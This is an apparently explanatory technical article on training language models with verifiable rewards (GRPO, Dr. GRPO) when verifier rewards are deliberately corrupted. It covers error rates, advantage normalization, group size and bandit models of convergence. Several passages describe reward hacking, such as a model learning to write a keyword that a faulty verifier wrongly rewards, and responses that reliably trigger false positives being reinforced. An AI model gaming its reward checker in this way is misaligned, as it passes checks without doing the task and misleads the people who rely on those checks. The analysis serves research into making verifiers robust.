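# Training language models with deliberately corrupted verifiable rewards

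## Verifiable-reward training and the ways its rewards are corrupted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models to reason. The model writes several responses to a question, a program called the verifier checks each one, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the responses that passed. The verifier may compare a final number with an answer key, run code against unit tests, or have a second language model judge the response. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name RLVR to Tülu 3, an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, and credit the method's spread to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

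Verifiable-reward training is cheap because it needs no human graders, but the model learns from each response only through the reward the verifier assigns. To find out how much the accuracy of these rewards matters, researchers corrupt them deliberately and compare the trained model with one that learned from correct rewards. They flip a share of the rewards, assign them at random, put wrong answers in the answer key, or reward only format.

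### One training step

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating. The standard algorithm for this training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

The model first samples a group of G responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used 16. The verifier then gives each response a reward, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pass rate, g, is the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly. The algorithm has access only to the rewards of the G responses, not to g.

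GRPO next turns each reward into an advantage, which places the response above or below the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a group of 8 with 3 correct responses, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484, or about −0.77. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which gives +1.21 and −0.72. The group mean serves as the baseline, which the older algorithm PPO estimates by training a separate model about as large as the one being trained.

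GRPO compares each reward only with the others in its group, so if all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient. DAPO, the GRPO variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, discards such groups.

In the update, the trainer pushes up the probability of every token in a response with positive advantage and pushes down every token in a response with negative advantage. The samples come from a copy of the model frozen just before the update, so GRPO tracks for each token the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and caps what a large change in that ratio can earn:

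objective = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ]

Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in one of the three correct responses adds ρ × 1.29 to the objective until its ratio reaches 1.2. Above that ratio the term stays at 1.55 and its gradient is zero. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response stops improving the objective once the ratio falls to 0.8. The penalty for making a wrong response more likely has no such limit, because the minimum is then the unclipped term. Every ratio equals 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping matters only if the trainer takes further steps on the same samples.

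The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually its own starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but its rewards came from a learned reward model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the penalty keeps the model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier's accuracy isn't limited to such a region. They drop the term, as do Plesner and colleagues. Their reasoning holds for a verifier that is always right, but if the verifier's errors depend on what the model writes, the original reason for the penalty applies again.

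Liu and colleagues also object to two of GRPO's divisions. Dividing by response length penalizes each token of a wrong 2,000-token response half as much as each token of a wrong 1,000-token response, so training favors long wrong responses over short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. In a group with 1 correct response out of 8, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, twice what a correct response gets in the example group, which has 3. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, so the advantages in the example group become +0.625 and −0.375.

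### False positives, false negatives and signal strength

The clean reward is the reward that a correct verifier would give. It depends on what the designer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a designer who wants valid reasoning should also treat a right answer from faulty steps as an error. Most studies judge correctness only by the final answer or the test results.

Against the clean reward a verifier can fail in two directions. The false positive rate a is the share of wrong responses that receive reward 1. The false negative rate b is the share of correct responses that receive reward 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected observed reward is then a straight-line function of the clean one:

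expected reward = a + J × clean reward, where J = 1 − a − b

If a share g of the responses to a prompt are correct, the observed reward rate is q = a + J × g. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J = 0.7. In the group of 8, on average 2.4 of the 3 correct responses and 0.5 of the 5 wrong ones receive reward 1. The observed reward rate is therefore 2.9/8 = 0.3625, which matches the formula's 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.375.

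The verifier's signal strength, J, is the share of correct responses that pass minus the share of wrong responses that pass. Statisticians call it Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, right and wrong responses pass equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong responses pass more often than right ones, and training on the reward pushes the model toward wrong responses.

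Many experiments use symmetric flipping, which reverses each reward, whether 1 or 0, with the same probability p. Then a = b = p and J = 1 − 2p. Flipping 10% of rewards leaves J at 0.8, and flipping 40% leaves it at 0.2, a loss of four fifths of the signal. At 50%, correct and wrong responses are equally likely to get a reward of 1, so J is zero. Flipping 100% gives J = −1, which reverses the signal without weakening it. J is also zero if every response gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, since then a = 0.3 and b = 0.7.

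Flipping rewards with 50% probability is equivalent to assigning them by coin toss only if each response gets its own toss. If one toss decides whether to flip a whole group, each reward on its own still looks like a coin toss. But in a group with 3 correct and 5 wrong responses, the correct ones share one value and the wrong ones share the other, so the only missing information is which value means correct. Experiments can also exempt part of the reward from flipping. Plesner and colleagues gave −0.25 to any response without a code block and never flipped that penalty, so even their 50% runs taught the model to produce code in the right format.

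### Why corrupt rewards on purpose

Real verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based answer matcher, against 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language-model judge. Taking the false negative rate as b and the false positive rate as a, J is near 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the judge. Published "false negative rates" do not always measure b, however. Cai and colleagues motivate their work with an analysis in which over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct, and they call this a false negative rate. It is a share of the rejected responses, whereas b is a share of the correct ones. For example, if a checker rejects 100 responses, 38 of them correct, and accepts 100 other responses that are all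 correct, b is 38/138, or about 28%.

Numbers like these don't measure how the errors affect training. Swapping one real verifier for another simultaneously changes how often errors occur, in which direction, and on which responses, as Plesner and colleagues note about their own comparison of two judge models. In a controlled corruption experiment, researchers instead start with a checker they trust, add a known error during training, and score the trained model with the uncorrupted checker. Any gap between that model and a cleanly trained one then comes from the added error, apart from run-to-run variation, which can be estimated by repeating the runs. Plesner and colleagues chose programming tasks partly because unit tests provide such a trusted baseline, though they note that a finite set of tests (three per problem in their data) cannot prove a program correct on every input.

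The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If c of n samples for a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct out of 16 samples, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. Reporting more than one k matters because training can raise pass@1 just by concentrating probability on responses that the model already favored, which researchers call sharpening. Rad and colleagues cite evidence that RLVR mainly lifts pass@1 and can shrink coverage at large k.

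### What experimenters corrupt

Two properties distinguish the designs better than the error rate does. The first is whether errors are resampled or persistent. The experimenter draws a resampled error afresh each time a question comes up, while a persistent error recurs for the same question or the same kind of response. Suppose training passes over the data ten times and the corruption reverses 10% of rewards, question by question. Resampled errors would reverse each question's rewards on one pass on average, whereas persistent errors would reverse them on every pass for one question in ten and leave the other questions correct. The second property is whether the error depends on what the response contains, which matters because a model can learn to produce content that earns undeserved reward.

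| What the experimenter changes | Resampled or persistent | Depends on the response's content? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of one response | Resampled | No |
| All rewards in a group, by one draw | Resampled | No |
| Single unit-test results | Resampled in Plesner and colleagues' design | No |
| All rewards for a chosen set of questions | Persistent if the choice is made once | No, only on the question |
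| The answer key | Persistent | Yes: a response that matches the false key gains |
| Reward for wrong responses with a chosen feature | Persistent | Yes |
| The whole rule, replaced by a coin toss | Resampled | No |
| The whole rule, replaced by a format check | Persistent | Yes, entirely |

Plesner and colleagues compared four of the resampled designs. Their reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes, so a group's results form a grid with one row per response and one column per test. They flipped single cells, whole rows, whole columns, or the entire grid. If a program passes all three of its tests, flipping one cell lowers its reward from 1 to 2/3, while flipping its row lowers it to 0. With flip probability p, all four designs give a response with clean reward r the same expected reward, p + (1 − 2p)r. The designs differ in which errors occur together, and so in whether they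 preserve the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not imitate a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes, because every error is redrawn at each encounter.

Corrupting the answer key leaves the checking program intact but gives it a wrong answer to check against. Responses that match the false key receive a reward of 1, and all others, including correct ones, receive 0. If the model never produces the false answer, all its responses fail and the prompt contributes no gradient. If the false answer is a mistake the model often makes, training reinforces that mistake. Zhu and Kang, in a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, built their false keys from the model's own wrong answers.

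Replacing the whole rule removes the correctness check. Rewards assigned by coin toss have J = 0 by construction, yet some models score higher after training on them. For a format check, such as giving reward 1 to any response with a boxed final answer, J depends on the responses. It is positive if correct responses follow the format more often than wrong ones, and it drops to zero once every response follows the format.

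The rates a and b are also harder to define when a verifier's errors depend on content. Cai and colleagues assume that the rates do not vary with the prompt or the response. They acknowledge that real verifiers break this assumption, and treat a and b as effective averages. But these averages change as the model's responses change. For example, a verifier might be perfect except that it also passes any wrong response containing the word "python". If 1% of wrong responses contain the word at the start of training, a is 0.01 and J is 0.99. If the model learns to write the word every time, a becomes 1 and J becomes 0, even though the verifier is the same.

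## What one flipped reward does to the update: pass rate, group size and normalization

Because GRPO computes advantages from the whole group, one flipped reward changes the advantage of every response in it. In the earlier group of 8 with 3 correct responses, the clean advantages are +1.29 for correct responses and −0.77 for wrong ones. If the verifier wrongly passes one of the five wrong responses, the group has four rewards of 1 and four of 0, which normalize to +1 and −1. The advantage of the wrongly passed response rises from −0.77 to +1, while those of the three correct responses fall from +1.29 to +1 and those of the other four wrong responses fall from −0.77 to −1.

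A short calculation gives the average effect of such errors, assuming that the verifier errs at fixed rates a and b, independently for each response, and that every error is a fresh draw. It does not cover errors that depend on a response's content, or flips that affect a whole group at once.

### Subtracting the group mean

Let uᵢ be the clean reward of response i, and v the mean of the clean rewards in its group. With the sampled responses fixed, the average over the verifier's errors (written E[·]) follows the straight-line formula from the previous section, both for each reward and for the group mean:

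E[rᵢ] = a + J × uᵢ

E[m] = a + J × v

E[rᵢ − m] = J × (uᵢ − v)

The false positive rate a raises every expected reward by the same amount, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. This leaves the clean difference from the mean, multiplied by J. In the example group, a verifier with J = 0.7 turns the clean differences of +0.625 and −0.375 into +0.44 and −0.26 on average.

The same factor appears in pairs of responses. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, identify the GRPO gradient as a U-statistic, an estimator that averages over combinations of samples. Without the division by the standard deviation, those combinations are pairs, and a pair contributes to the gradient only if its two rewards differ. When one response is correct and the other wrong, the verifier ranks them in the right order with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), in the reverse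 order with probability a × b, and otherwise gives them equal rewards. The first probability minus the second is 1 − a − b, or J. With 20% symmetric flips, 64% of such pairs are ranked correctly, 4% are reversed, and 32% tie.

These are averages, and a single group can differ a great deal from them. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers a judge whose scores carry random Gaussian errors, and finds that after centering, each response's observed gap from the mean equals its true gap plus its own error minus the group's average error. Centering therefore removes an error that all the responses share but leaves nearly all of an error in only one of them.

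### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by s, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The errors change s as well, so one cannot average the top and bottom of the fraction separately. For rewards of 0 and 1, though, s² = m(1 − m), and two identities hold in every group (leaving out the tiny constant δ):

Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

Σᵢ Aᵢ rᵢ = G × s

The second identity means that the advantages of responses with reward 1 add up to G × s, so by the first identity the advantages of responses with reward 0 add up to −G × s. Each response gets reward 1 with probability q, so averaged over many groups, a response with reward 1 has an advantage of E[s]/q and a response with reward 0 has an advantage of −E[s]/(1 − q). The gap between them is E[s]/(q(1 − q)).

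A correct response gets reward 1 with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference is again J, so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

push = J × E[s] / (q(1 − q))

This gap is the strength of the push toward correct responses. Leaving aside GRPO's division by response length, the expected gradient of the first step after sampling is the push times the gradient of the pass rate g. To get E[s] for a group of G, one sums over k, the number of responses with reward 1:

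E[s] = Σₖ C(G, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴳ⁻ᵏ √( (k/G)(1 − k/G) )

As the group grows, s approaches √(q(1 − q)) and the push approaches J / √(q(1 − q)). Because this limit depends on q as well as J, two verifiers with the same J but different false positive rates can produce pushes of different strength.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with large groups and random errors, the expected GRPO gradient for a prompt equals the clean one multiplied by J × √(g(1 − g)) / √(q(1 − q)). Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is exactly J. The proof treats the standard deviation as a known property of the prompt, but a real trainer has to estimate it from a few responses. This difference matters in small groups, as the worked example below shows.

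Hou (2026) argues instead, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, that when flips are symmetric, normalization cancels the factor J exactly and leaves only the extra variance. Hou's reasoning is that symmetric flips turn the expected reward into a shifted and rescaled copy of the clean reward, and that shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change the normalized advantage.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because GRPO normalizes the rewards the verifier assigns, which are still zeros and ones after flipping, and not their expected values. At a pass rate of 50%, for example, symmetric flips leave q at 50%. The standard deviation then has the same distribution with and without flips, so dividing by it offsets none of the reduction, and the push falls by the full factor J. More generally, Plesner and colleagues point out that because normalization is nonlinear, corruption schemes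 with equal expected rewards can have unequal expected advantages.

Hou's second argument concerns Adam, the optimizer that converts gradients into weight changes. Adam divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels a uniform rescaling. But that estimate also includes the noise that wrong rewards add, and dividing by it cannot restore the signal-to-noise ratio. Plesner and colleagues conclude from Adam only that a gradient 0.6 times as strong need not produce a weight change 0.6 times as large.

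### The same verifier with a weak model and a strong one

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, the trainer samples groups of 8, and the verifier flips 20% of rewards. Then J = 0.6 and q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. The figures that follow are calculated from the formulas above, not measured in training runs.

About 66% of the groups (0.95⁸) contain no correct response. With clean rewards, all eight responses in such a group score zero, so the group contributes no gradient. With flips, about 83% of these groups contain at least one false positive and therefore produce an update. Out of every 100 groups, 34 produce an update with clean rewards and 88 do with the noisy verifier. Of those 88, 55 contain no correct response.

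In the most common case of this kind, a single wrong response gets reward 1. Its advantage is +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38. A lone correct response would produce the same advantages, so GRPO reinforces the false positive just as strongly.

When errors are random, each response in an all-wrong group is equally likely to be the false positive. Its expected advantage is therefore zero, and over many groups the updates tend to cancel, adding noise to training but no consistent direction. A response that reliably triggers a false positive would instead receive the +2.65 advantage every time.

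Of all the responses that get reward 1, the share that are correct is

g(1 − b) / q

For this model the share is 0.04/0.23, or about 17%. For a model with a pass rate of 50%, the same verifier gives 0.40/0.50, or 80%. Model strength matters mainly because a stronger model produces more correct responses for the verifier to pass and fewer wrong ones for it to pass by mistake. If the pass rate rises early in training, the share rises too, and later reinforcement is more accurate.

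Plesner and colleagues measured this share, called precision, for each of their two judge models on the outputs of the model that judge was training. A difference in precision between the judges could therefore come from the judges or from the models they were training.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no correct response | Rewarded responses that are correct | Share of the clean push that GRPO keeps, groups of 8 | Share it keeps, very large groups |
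|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 17% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | under 0.001% | 94% | 55% | 51% |

*Calculated for 20% symmetric flips.*

The last two columns rise and then fall because symmetric flips affect a model with pass rate p the same way as one with pass rate 1 − p, with correct and incorrect responses swapped. At a pass rate of 95%, nearly all rewarded responses are correct, but so are 83% of the responses that get reward 0. If only one response in a group gets reward 0, its normalized advantage is −2.65, and it is usually correct. The flips therefore rarely reinforce a strong model's wrong answers, but they still penalize some of its correct ones.

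Hou tested a base model, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time. Hou calculates that 99.4% of groups of 8 would then be entirely wrong, and that a run of 6,400 groups would contain about 40 with any correct responses. If the verifier also flipped 10% of rewards, more than half of the groups would produce an update, but fewer than 1 in 100 rewarded responses would be correct. Hou avoided the problem by putting three worked examples in the prompt, which raised the pass rate to 18.3%.

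Even with clean rewards, training results depend heavily on chance when the pass rate is very low. Hou trained the same model with a bare question as the prompt, starting from a pass rate of 0.23%. After 80 steps, one random seed had reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. At the starting pass rate, each step averaged about 0.6 correct responses among 256, so the few that happened to appear dominated the gradient.

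### What a larger group can and cannot do

With clean rewards, sampling more responses per prompt makes groups with no correct response much rarer. At a pass rate of 5%, their share falls from 66% at G = 8 to 44% at G = 16 and about 4% at G = 64. A larger group also estimates the baseline more accurately. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as groups grow, GRPO approaches the performance of an algorithm that uses the model's true expected reward as the baseline.

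A larger group does not raise J. In a group of 64 at a 5% pass rate, an average of 3.2 responses are correct. The verifier that flips 20% of rewards passes an average of 2.6 of them, along with 12.2 wrong ones, so still only 17% of the rewarded responses are correct. The larger group has many more pairs of a correct and a wrong response, but in each pair the correct response's expected reward is still higher by only J.

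At a 5% pass rate, the push formula gives a clean push of 2.47 in groups of 8 responses and 4.59 in very large groups, because far fewer of the large groups are empty. The noisy push also rises, but only from 1.23 to 1.43, so the share of the clean push that GRPO keeps falls from 50% to 31%, as the table shows.

More samples help by averaging out the scatter, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If errors are independent and correct and wrong responses produce gradients of similar size, corruption multiplies the ratio of signal to scatter by roughly J × √(g(1 − g)) / √(q(1 − q)), which is also the correlation between the observed and the clean reward. Matching the clean ratio would therefore take about 2.8 times as many responses at a pass rate of 50%, and about 10 times as many at 5%.

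Real verifier errors may not be independent. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which verifier failures across eight responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, on a scale where 0 means responses to one prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts and 1 means they are identical. They caution that the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of this correlation. To the extent that errors occur together, an extra response to the same prompt adds less information than the calculation assumes, and an extra prompt would help more.

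Zhou and colleagues also derive a rule for the best group size, which balances more responses per prompt against more prompts. The optimum depends on the training data and model architecture but not on the training budget. Their derivation does not account for verifier errors, so it is unclear whether the same optimum holds for a noisy verifier.

### Dropping the standard deviation, or the groups without contrast

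Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Its push is J × (1 − 1/G), which is a fraction J of the clean push at every pass rate and group size. In the worked example, a lone false positive gets +0.875 instead of the +2.65 it would get with that division, and the other seven responses get −0.125 each.

The relative size of the advantages across groups matters more than their absolute size. In a group split evenly between rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives a rewarded response +1 and Dr. GRPO gives it +0.5. A lone reward therefore counts 2.65 times as much as a reward in an even group under GRPO, and 1.75 times as much under Dr. GRPO. When a weak model is trained with a noisy verifier, most lone rewards are false, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the groups with the least reliable rewards.

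For one prompt with a large group, GRPO and Dr. GRPO end up with the same ratio of signal to scatter. Dr. GRPO is therefore not more robust by the margin in the table, where it keeps 60% of the push and GRPO keeps 31% to 60%. At a 5% pass rate, flipping 20% of the rewards nearly doubles their standard deviation, from 0.22 to 0.42. Dr. GRPO doesn't rescale the rewards, so that increase goes straight into the gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the increase but shrinks the signal by the same factor.

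They do differ in how they weight prompts. With clean rewards and groups of 8, GRPO weights a prompt with a 5% pass rate 1.33 times as heavily as one with a 50% pass rate. Flipping 20% of rewards reduces this ratio to 1.11, because a noisy verifier gives nearly every group a mix of ones and zeros. El Mansouri and colleagues also describe this flattening. Random errors keep the observed standard deviation away from zero, so dividing by it no longer produces extreme weights for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

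Discarding groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, removes no reward signal but can change the rest of the update. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the gradient can be nonzero even when the advantage is zero, because a KL penalty pulls the model toward its reference model. Discarding the group removes that pull for the prompt. If the trainer averages over only the remaining groups, each of them also gets more weight.

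Filtering makes clean training on hard prompts more efficient, but random verifier errors remove most of that advantage. With clean rewards, the filter in the worked example discards 66% of groups, and every group it keeps contains a correct response. With 20% of rewards flipped, it discards only 12%, because one false positive is enough to keep an all-wrong group. The push per kept group falls from 7.35 to 1.41, or 19% of the clean value. When the trainer averages over all groups instead, the push falls to 50% of its clean value.

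These rates assume that every question has the same pass rate, but in real datasets pass rates vary between questions. At a pass rate of 18.3%, the formula predicts that 80% of groups of 8 contain mixed rewards. In Hou's two clean runs, 72% and 44% of the first batch remained after the filter. Questions that the model always or never solves produce more groups with identical rewards than the formula predicts from the average pass rate.

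### Measurements from training runs

The derivation predicts the first gradient step. Accuracy after hundreds of steps also depends on many other factors, including clipping, the KL penalty and how close the clean run is to its accuracy ceiling.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K in groups of 5, flipping rewards at five pairs of rates. Final accuracy was 74.3% with clean rewards and fell with J, to 71.1% at J = 0.8, 65.9% at J = 0.5 and 48.4% at J = 0.1. This order agrees with the theory. The drops in accuracy were not proportional to the drops in J, but the theory doesn't predict that they would be.

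Hou's runs with standard GRPO, in groups of 8, lost less accuracy. With 10% flips, two seeds kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain of clean training after 80 steps. With 30% flips, where J is 0.4, they kept 61% and 83% of the gain at step 60, measured on a different set of questions. Hou takes the small loss at 10% as evidence that normalization cancels J. The result is equally consistent with J weakening every update while the clean run was already nearing its plateau, where weaker updates would reduce accuracy only slightly. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the early slopes of the learning curves or the gradients themselves.

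Few experiments compare the two forms of normalization under the same errors. El Mansouri and colleagues come closest. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with both algorithms, using two off-the-shelf reward models as verifiers:

| Verifier | GRPO accuracy | Dr. GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model (a ≈ 0.22, b ≈ 0.32) | 76.5% | 72.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model (a ≈ 0.02, b ≈ 0.39) | 72.4% | 70.9% |

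GRPO finished ahead of Dr. GRPO each time, but it lost at least as much to the errors. The losses were similar with the Llama-based verifier (1.9 and 1.7 points), and GRPO lost more with AceMath (6.0 points against 3.4). Each entry comes from one fixed seed, and a reward model's errors depend on the response, so the table is weak evidence about random flips. In the runs with artificial flips, GRPO lost 2.7 points at a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, while Dr. GRPO lost 4.9 at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Both the algorithm and the direction of the errors differ between these runs, so they don't show which one caused the larger loss.

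With clean rewards, the choice of normalization and baseline seems to matter little, at least in a short run of a small model. Hou compared four variants over 80 steps. Their two-seed averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored highest, but its lead was no larger than the difference between seeds.

Some evidence suggests that the interaction between group size and the standard deviation shows up in trained models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity, with no verifier errors. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted end point of training by up to 0.19, and the shift did not rise or fall steadily with group size. Trained 9-billion-parameter models landed within 0.01 of the prediction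 for groups of 4 and 8. This supports calculating the effect for the actual group size, as the sum for E[s] does, rather than relying on the large-group limit.

There is less evidence on the effect of group size under verifier noise. El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of 5, Hou used groups of 8, and Plesner and colleagues used groups of 16, but none of them varied the size at a fixed flip rate. Comparing the studies with each other can't isolate the effect, because they also differ in model, task and training setup. For instance, El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping from their main runs. When they restored a standard form of it in a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy under noisy rewards rose by 5.7 to 6.8 points. They did not repeat the test with clean rewards, so it can't show whether clipping protected against the noise or would have helped without it too.

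## Does noise slow training or change where it ends? The bandit model and its tests

As long as J is positive, a noisy verifier still pushes GRPO toward correct responses on average, but more weakly. The weaker push might only delay training, or it might leave the model permanently less accurate. Rad and colleagues argue that noise mainly slows training, or "rate, not fate". They derive this claim from a model of training simple enough to solve on paper, and it holds only under conditions that real runs often don't meet.

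### Responses as arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms whose payoffs are unknown. Rad and colleagues treat every prompt as a separate bandit. A language model can write a vast number of responses to one prompt, but these tend to fall into a few recurring types, such as a particular algorithm or mistake. Each type is one arm, either correct or wrong. The pass rate g is the total probability of the correct types.

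In the bandit, each type has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The push toward correct responses is the large-group value from the previous section, J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

The average update changes each score by the learning rate η, times the push, times the sensitivity of g to that score. For a correct type with probability π, that sensitivity is π(1 − g). For a wrong type it is −πg. The resulting change in g is each score's change multiplied by the same sensitivity again, so the sensitivities enter squared. Adding them up over all types gives

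dg/dt = η × (J / σ) × [g(1 − g)]² × (S₊ + S₋)

Here t counts update steps. S₊ is the chance that two randomly drawn correct responses belong to the same type, and S₋ is the corresponding chance for wrong responses. With one correct and one wrong type, S₊ + S₋ is 2. With four equally likely correct types and ten equally likely wrong ones, it is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the pass rate rises about a sixth as fast.

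With clean rewards, σ equals √(g(1 − g)) and the speed is proportional to [g(1 − g)]^1.5. Learning is therefore fastest at a pass rate of 50%, about 12 times as fast as at 5% or 95%. Symmetric flips lower the peak speed but leave it at 50%. One-sided errors shift the peak slightly, to a pass rate of about 53% with 30% false positives and no false negatives.

### Three regimes

When 0 < g < 1, every factor in the equation except J is positive, so g rises toward 1 if J is positive and falls toward 0 if J is negative. In the negative case, more training makes the model worse. If J = 0, g does not change on average, but it still moves randomly in a real run because the groups are finite.

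The probabilities within each class also change. When J is positive, the most common correct types gain probability at the expense of the other correct types until one has nearly all of it, while the probabilities of the wrong types even out. When J is negative, the probability concentrates in the same way among the wrong types, until the model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

All of these changes share the factor J/σ. For a given prompt, a noisy run with positive J therefore passes through the same mixtures of solution types as a clean run from the same starting point, but at a different speed. Rad and colleagues also show that clipping leaves the equation unchanged in the limit of small update steps, though with larger steps it can add a bias.

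### How much slower

Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. Their project page gives a shorter equation in which the speed is J times the clean speed, which would make that estimate exact, but this equation uses the clean standard deviation. In the full equation, GRPO's speed relative to a clean run is the large-group multiplier from the previous section, J × √(g(1 − g)) / √(q(1 − q)). The inverse of that multiplier is the factor by which the number of steps grows for the same small gain. The values below are for 25% symmetric flips, where J is 0.5.

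| Pass rate | Steps needed, relative to clean rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 20% or 80% | 2.4 times |
| 5% or 95% | 4.1 times |
| 1% or 99% | 8.8 times |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 27 times |

*Calculated for GRPO with large groups.*

With one correct and one wrong type, raising the pass rate from 5% to 95% takes 2.8 times as many steps as with clean rewards, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes 6.4 times as many. For Dr. GRPO, whose multiplier is J, the bandit model gives exactly twice as many steps as with clean rewards at every pass rate.

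The slowdown keeps growing as accuracy nears its maximum. Rad and colleagues find that with clean rewards the share of wrong responses shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, but if the verifier rejects some correct responses it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the share to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many in a clean run. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, the noisy run's slower progress looks like a lower limit on its accuracy.

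### When the destination does change

In the equation, a pass rate of zero never grows, because there is no correct type to reinforce. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a prompt that the model solves once in a million tries is effectively stuck for the length of a normal run. Noise leaves more prompts stuck, since it slows learning most where the pass rate is lowest. Such a prompt stays stuck in the bandit model, where each prompt learns alone, but in a real language model all prompts share the same weights, so training on easier prompts may raise the pass rate on harder ones.

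The equation also assumes that, for a given prompt, every wrong type has the same chance of passing and every correct type has the same chance of failing. If the verifier always accepts one particular mistake, that mistake receives as much reward as a correct answer, so training does not steer the model away from it.

J can also differ between prompts. Suppose a verifier is always right on 90% of prompts and always reverses the reward on the other 10%, so that J averages 0.8. In the bandit model, the pass rate reaches 1 on the first group and falls to 0 on the second. If the verifier instead reversed each reward independently with 10% probability, the pass rate on every prompt would rise toward 1.

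Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster by prompt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false positives that arise naturally from incomplete unit tests. Its results in three model families agree with the regimes that Rad and colleagues describe, but the false positives were very unevenly spread. Repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 training tasks would remove about half of them. The within-group error correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, also suggests clustering, with the same caveat about prompt difficulty.

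A KL penalty changes the destination even when the errors are purely random. The penalty pulls g back toward the starting model's pass rate, g₀, and the pull grows as the model moves away. Training stops making progress where the pull balances the push:

β × [ln(g / (1 − g)) − ln(g₀ / (1 − g₀))] = η × (J / σ) × g(1 − g) × (S₊ + S₋)

This is the simpler of the two versions that Rad and colleagues analyze. Its penalty depends only on the split between correct and wrong responses. They prove that for any positive β and a fixed mix of types, the equation has exactly one solution and training converges to it. The noise enters the equation through J, on the right-hand side.

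For example, with a starting pass rate of 20% and η(S₊ + S₋)/β fixed at 10, the final pass rate is 87% with clean rewards, 69% with 25% symmetric flips (J = 0.5), and 39% with 40% flips (J = 0.2). Extra steps don't close these gaps, because each run has already reached its balance point. A weaker penalty moves all three endpoints toward 100%, and a stronger one moves them toward 20%.

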